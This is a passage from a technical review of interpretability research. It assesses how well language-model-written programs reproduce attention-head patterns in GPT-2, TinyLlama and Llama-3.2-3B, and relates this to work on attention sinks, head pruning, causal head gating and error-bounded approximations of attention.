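| sat | Real | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| | Program | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The smaller entries add up to 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2 and the larger ones to 1.3 + 1.5 = 2.8, so the IoU is 1.2/2.8, or 43%. This looks worse than it is, since the program puts 60% of the attention in the right place. Misplaced attention counts twice, because it lowers the top of the fraction and raises the bottom. If a program misplaces a share t of the attention on average, then

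IoU = (1 − t) / (1 + t)

In the example, t is 0.4.

The best program for each head had an average IoU of 69% in GPT-2, 74% in TinyLlama and 79% in Llama-3.2-3B. By the formula, the programs misplace at least 18%, 15% and 12% of the attention. They matched the heads much better than random or uniform attention did, though BERT's heads were much harder to fit. Hayes and colleagues suggest that scores rise with size because heads in larger models have narrower roles. Three models are too few to settle this, and scores might also rise simply because larger models have more heads with very simple patterns.

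Despite these averages, the fit is poor for a substantial fraction of heads, which score below 60%. An appendix to the paper gives lower averages, 61% for GPT-2 and 67% for TinyLlama, without explaining the difference.

### Programs written for other heads

For 95.8% of heads in GPT-2 (all but six) and 99.9% in TinyLlama (all but one), the best program was one that the language model had written for a different head. According to the appendix, the programs written for each head averaged an IoU of only 46% on that head in GPT-2 and 28% in TinyLlama.

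The language model was therefore poor at describing the head it was shown, and the good scores depend on searching the whole pool. A program written for one head can still correctly describe another. If forty heads attend to the previous token, one program can describe them all. But the search can also favour a general program over a more informative one. Suppose a head gives 75% of its attention to the first token and 25% to the latest verb. A program that always chooses the first token scores 60%. One that always chooses the latest verb scores only 14%, although it identifies the only part of the head's attention that depends on the text.

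In Llama-3.2-3B, a small number of programs recur in nearly all the layers. Hayes and colleagues think these programs identify the right family of behaviour for most heads but miss the variations within it. Many heads in this model attend mainly to the first token and occasionally do something else.

### Running the model with the programs in place

To test the programs, Hayes and colleagues used them to overwrite the heads' attention patterns while the model ran, starting with the heads that had the highest IoU. Replacing the patterns of a quarter of the heads raised perplexity on TinyStories by an average of 16% across the three models, which is an increase of about 0.15 in loss. These heads were the easiest to describe, and the programs had been written using the same kind of text. Replacing the patterns of heads with lower IoU raised perplexity more.

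The models also answered multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks on science, common sense and cause and effect. Replacing up to 30–40% of the heads did not significantly reduce accuracy. With 200 questions per benchmark, a score near 50% has a margin of error of about seven percentage points, so a modest loss on any one benchmark could go unnoticed.

Hayes and colleagues conclude that their method can "almost completely capture the functional role" of up to 30–40% of heads. But the programs replace only the attention patterns and leave the original OV circuits in place, so half of each GPT-2 head's weights are still in use. Copy-suppression-preserving ablation was stricter in this respect because it also restricted L10H7's output.

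Replacing heads with programs is evidence that the programs capture the heads' attention only if unsuitable replacements do more harm. To test this, one control used six categories into which a language model had sorted the programs, and gave each head a random program from a category other than its own. Perplexity rose by more than 1,000% within the first 5–10% of heads replaced (7 to 14 heads in GPT-2). With a quarter of its heads replaced this way, Llama-3.2-3B answered 48% of PIQA's two-option questions correctly, about what guessing would achieve.

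The result shows that it matters where these heads attend. It is weaker evidence that the chosen programs are right, because a wrong pattern can do more harm than no pattern. A head that normally writes little may write a lot when a program forces it to attend to other words, and later layers then receive false information. The categories also overlap more than Hayes and colleagues intended, but this should have made the wrong programs less harmful.

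The second control set the heads' outputs to zero. In GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-3B, zeroing raised perplexity more than the programs did at every replacement level tested. In TinyLlama, the two methods did not differ visibly until about a quarter of the heads had been replaced. Hayes and colleagues infer that the first heads in the ranking attend mostly to the first token and contribute little.

The comparison with zeroing weakens the benchmark results even more. In GPT-2, replacing heads with programs gave almost the same accuracy as zeroing them, up to about half of the heads. In TinyLlama, this was true up to about a third. For these two models, good accuracy with 30–40% of heads replaced is therefore little evidence that the programs capture what the heads do. The perplexity results for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-3B are better evidence. It would also help to know how well the models do when every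 replaced head gets the same one-line program, which puts all attention on the first token.

### Heads that rest on the first token

When nothing in the text matches, heads often attend by default to the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports that the first token's keys and values are much shorter than those of other tokens. A short key can still attract attention if it points in nearly the same direction as the query. For a query of length 1, a key of length 2 in the same direction scores 2, while a key of length 10 at right angles scores 0.

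High IoU can be misleading for such heads. Suppose a head gives 95% of its attention to the first token and 5% to "Paris". Along some output direction, the head would write 0.1 if it attended only to the first token and 10 if it attended only to "Paris". With its actual attention, it writes 0.095 + 0.5, or about 0.6. A program that attends only to the first token has an IoU of 90% for this row, but it writes 0.1 and so loses five-sixths of the output, only slightly less than deleting the head would lose.

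In *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) removed heads one at a time from Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B. Removing a head that attended strongly to the first token hardly changed accuracy on MMLU, while the effects of removing other heads varied more. They then pruned many such heads together. At a pruning ratio of 25%, Llama-3.1-8B's average accuracy on eight benchmarks fell only from 67.3% to 63.1%, but its perplexity rose from 7.71 to 20.55. Another pruning method raised perplexity only to 10.75 but reduced accuracy to 57.2%. A model's predictions can thus change a lot while its multiple-choice accuracy changes little, which is another reason to give more weight to perplexity when judging the programs.

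Attention to the first token is also an unreliable sign that a head is idle. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 12 ways of finding idle heads in 14 models. They selected heads separately for each input, set those heads' outputs to zero and measured accuracy on MMLU. With the best alternative measure for each model, they could remove an average of 12.2% of heads while staying within 1% of the original accuracy, compared with only 4.6% when they selected heads by their attention to the first token.

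The size of a head's output relative to other heads in the same layer was the most reliable measure overall. It differed most from first-token attention in the OLMo-2 models. In one of them, output size identified 20.6% of heads as removable, while first-token attention identified 2.1%. But in Llama-3.2-3B, first-token attention was the best measure and identified 8.3%. A program that predicts only the attention pattern cannot show whether a head is idle, because that also depends on the values.

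A head that attends mostly to the first token may still be useful. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that these attention sinks prevent over-mixing, in which attention blends information from different tokens too much. On this view, the head helps by leaving the residual stream almost unchanged. Deleting it on texts where it behaves this way would do little harm, but making it attend to other tokens could do a lot, as the programs from the wrong category did.

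### How many heads a task needs

The benchmarks may also tolerate so many replacements because their questions require relatively few heads. *Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a way to estimate how many heads matter for a task. The method multiplies each head's output by a number between 0 and 1, called a gate, and adjusts all the gates together to improve the model's predictions on the task while keeping the model's weights fixed.

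A gate might end up near 1 because the head is useful or just because nothing pushed it down. Nam and colleagues therefore fit the gates twice more from the same starting point, once with slight pressure towards 1 and once with slight pressure towards 0. If a gate stays high under both, the head is facilitating. If it stays low under both, the head is interfering. If it follows the pressure, the head is irrelevant, with a score of

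g₊ × (1 − g₋)

where g₊ is the gate under upward pressure and g₋ the gate under downward pressure. For gates of 0.9 and 0.1, the score is 0.81.

They applied the method to four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, repeating each fit with ten random seeds. The table shows the number of heads with a score of at least 0.5. The last two columns are for Llama-3.2-3B, the model Hayes and colleagues also used.

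| Task | Irrelevant | Facilitating | Facilitating in all ten fits | Facilitating in at least one fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 63.0% | 25.6% | 1.5% | 67.9% |
| Common sense | 64.6% | 27.4% | 4.5% | 75.4% |
| Mathematics | 39.0% | 52.6% | 24.6% | 75.1% |

If nearly two-thirds of heads are irrelevant to common-sense questions, a model could lose 30–40% of its heads and still answer them. Mathematical problems would test the programs better, because they depend on more heads and require the model to write out several steps of reasoning.

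The last two columns show that a head can be "irrelevant" in one fit but not in another. Hardly any heads facilitate the common-sense task in every fit, but three-quarters do so in at least one. The model seems to contain many overlapping sets of heads that are each sufficient, so whether a head matters depends on which others are active. A program might therefore appear to replace a head successfully because other heads can do the same job. Nam and colleagues also note that their method identifies which heads matter but not what they compute.

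### An approximation with an error bound

Replacing heads and measuring perplexity shows how much the replacements worsen the model's predictions on the texts tested. *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (Gibson, 2025) uses an approximation with a mathematical bound on its error. It covers six of the 12 heads in GPT-2 Small's first layer, and these six spread their attention widely over the preceding text.

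Gibson splits each key into a part that depends on the token's position and a part that depends on the token itself. The split is approximate because layer normalisation mixes the two. The difference between the real attention weights a_i and the approximate ones b_i is measured by total variation distance:

TV = ½ Σ |a_i − b_i|

This is the share of attention that the approximation puts in the wrong place, or t in the formula for IoU. On 100 texts from OpenWebText, it was typically about 0.05, which corresponds to an IoU of 90%.

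To see what this means for the head's output, let v_i be the amount that full attention to token i would add to the input of some neuron in the MLP. The error in that neuron's input is

Σ (a_i − b_i) v_i

Both sets of weights sum to one, so any attention that the approximation takes from one token goes to another. The total amount moved is TV. Moving all of a head's attention from one token to another can change the result by at most the difference between the largest and smallest v, and moving a share of it can change the result by at most that share of the difference. Therefore

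|error| ≤ TV × (largest v − smallest v)

If the values lie between −1 and 3 and TV is 0.05, the error is at most 0.05 × 4 = 0.2. When the real head adds 2 to the neuron's input, the approximate one adds between 1.8 and 2.2.

The bound is too loose to be useful when the range of values is large compared with the head's output. If one token has a value of 100, the limit rises to 0.05 × 101, or about 5, and an output of 2 could become anything from −3 to 7. The actual error might still be tiny, but the bound no longer guarantees it. Gibson expects the approximation to be reliable for the neurons in the study because they add up contributions from many tokens, so moving 5% of the attention should not change the total drastically.

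Heads that attend mostly to the first token can fail this condition. If 95% of the attention goes to the first token, with a value of 0, and 5% goes to a token with a value of 10, the output is 0.5 and the bound is also 0.5. A program that attends only to the first token would then lose the whole output without exceeding the bound.

The inequality applies to any replacement for an attention pattern, including the Python programs. For GPT-2, the programs' average IoU of 69% corresponds to a total variation of at least 0.18, so the bound is more than three times as loose as Gibson's for the same range of values. The bound also covers only one head's immediate output, so when programs replace dozens of heads, it does not account for errors in early layers changing the values that later heads read.

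Gibson also makes further approximations that the bound does not cover. The approximate attention weights have the form

b_i = p_i c_i / Σ p_j c_j

where p_i depends on the position and c_i on the token. The denominator is an average of the content factors c_j, weighted by position. If a head spreads its attention over many tokens, this average should vary little within texts of the same kind. With 100 independent tokens of equal positional weight, it would vary only a tenth as much as the factor for a single token. Gibson therefore takes the denominators from one calibration text and uses them for all others. The six heads also get a single positional curve, so their combined effect becomes a weighted sum of fixed contributions from the words in the text.

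This simplified account makes it possible to find neurons that respond to the type of text. One neuron responds positively to signs of British English, such as "colour", "London" and "organisation", and negatively to "color", "Texas" and "organization". Gibson could identify it from the weights even though it had not been active on the calibration text.

On 1,000 other texts, the median correlation between the approximate and real contributions to these neurons was 0.95, and the approximation left a median of 14% of the variance unexplained. A correlation of 0.95 would leave only about 10% unexplained if the approximation also had the right average and scale, so some of the error is probably systematic. In the Bible, for example, common words such as "the" and "of" occur at an unusual rate, and the approximation consistently underestimated how much the six heads contributed to a neuron that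 responds to religious texts. A calibration text closer to the one under study should reduce such errors.

The method is also hard to extend to TinyLlama and Llama-3.2-3B, which use rotary position encoding. In these models, a head may prefer one token to another at some positions and reverse that preference at others, so position and content do not separate in the same way. Gibson took a preliminary look at Pythia models, which also use rotary encoding, and could not rule out that some heads behave like this.
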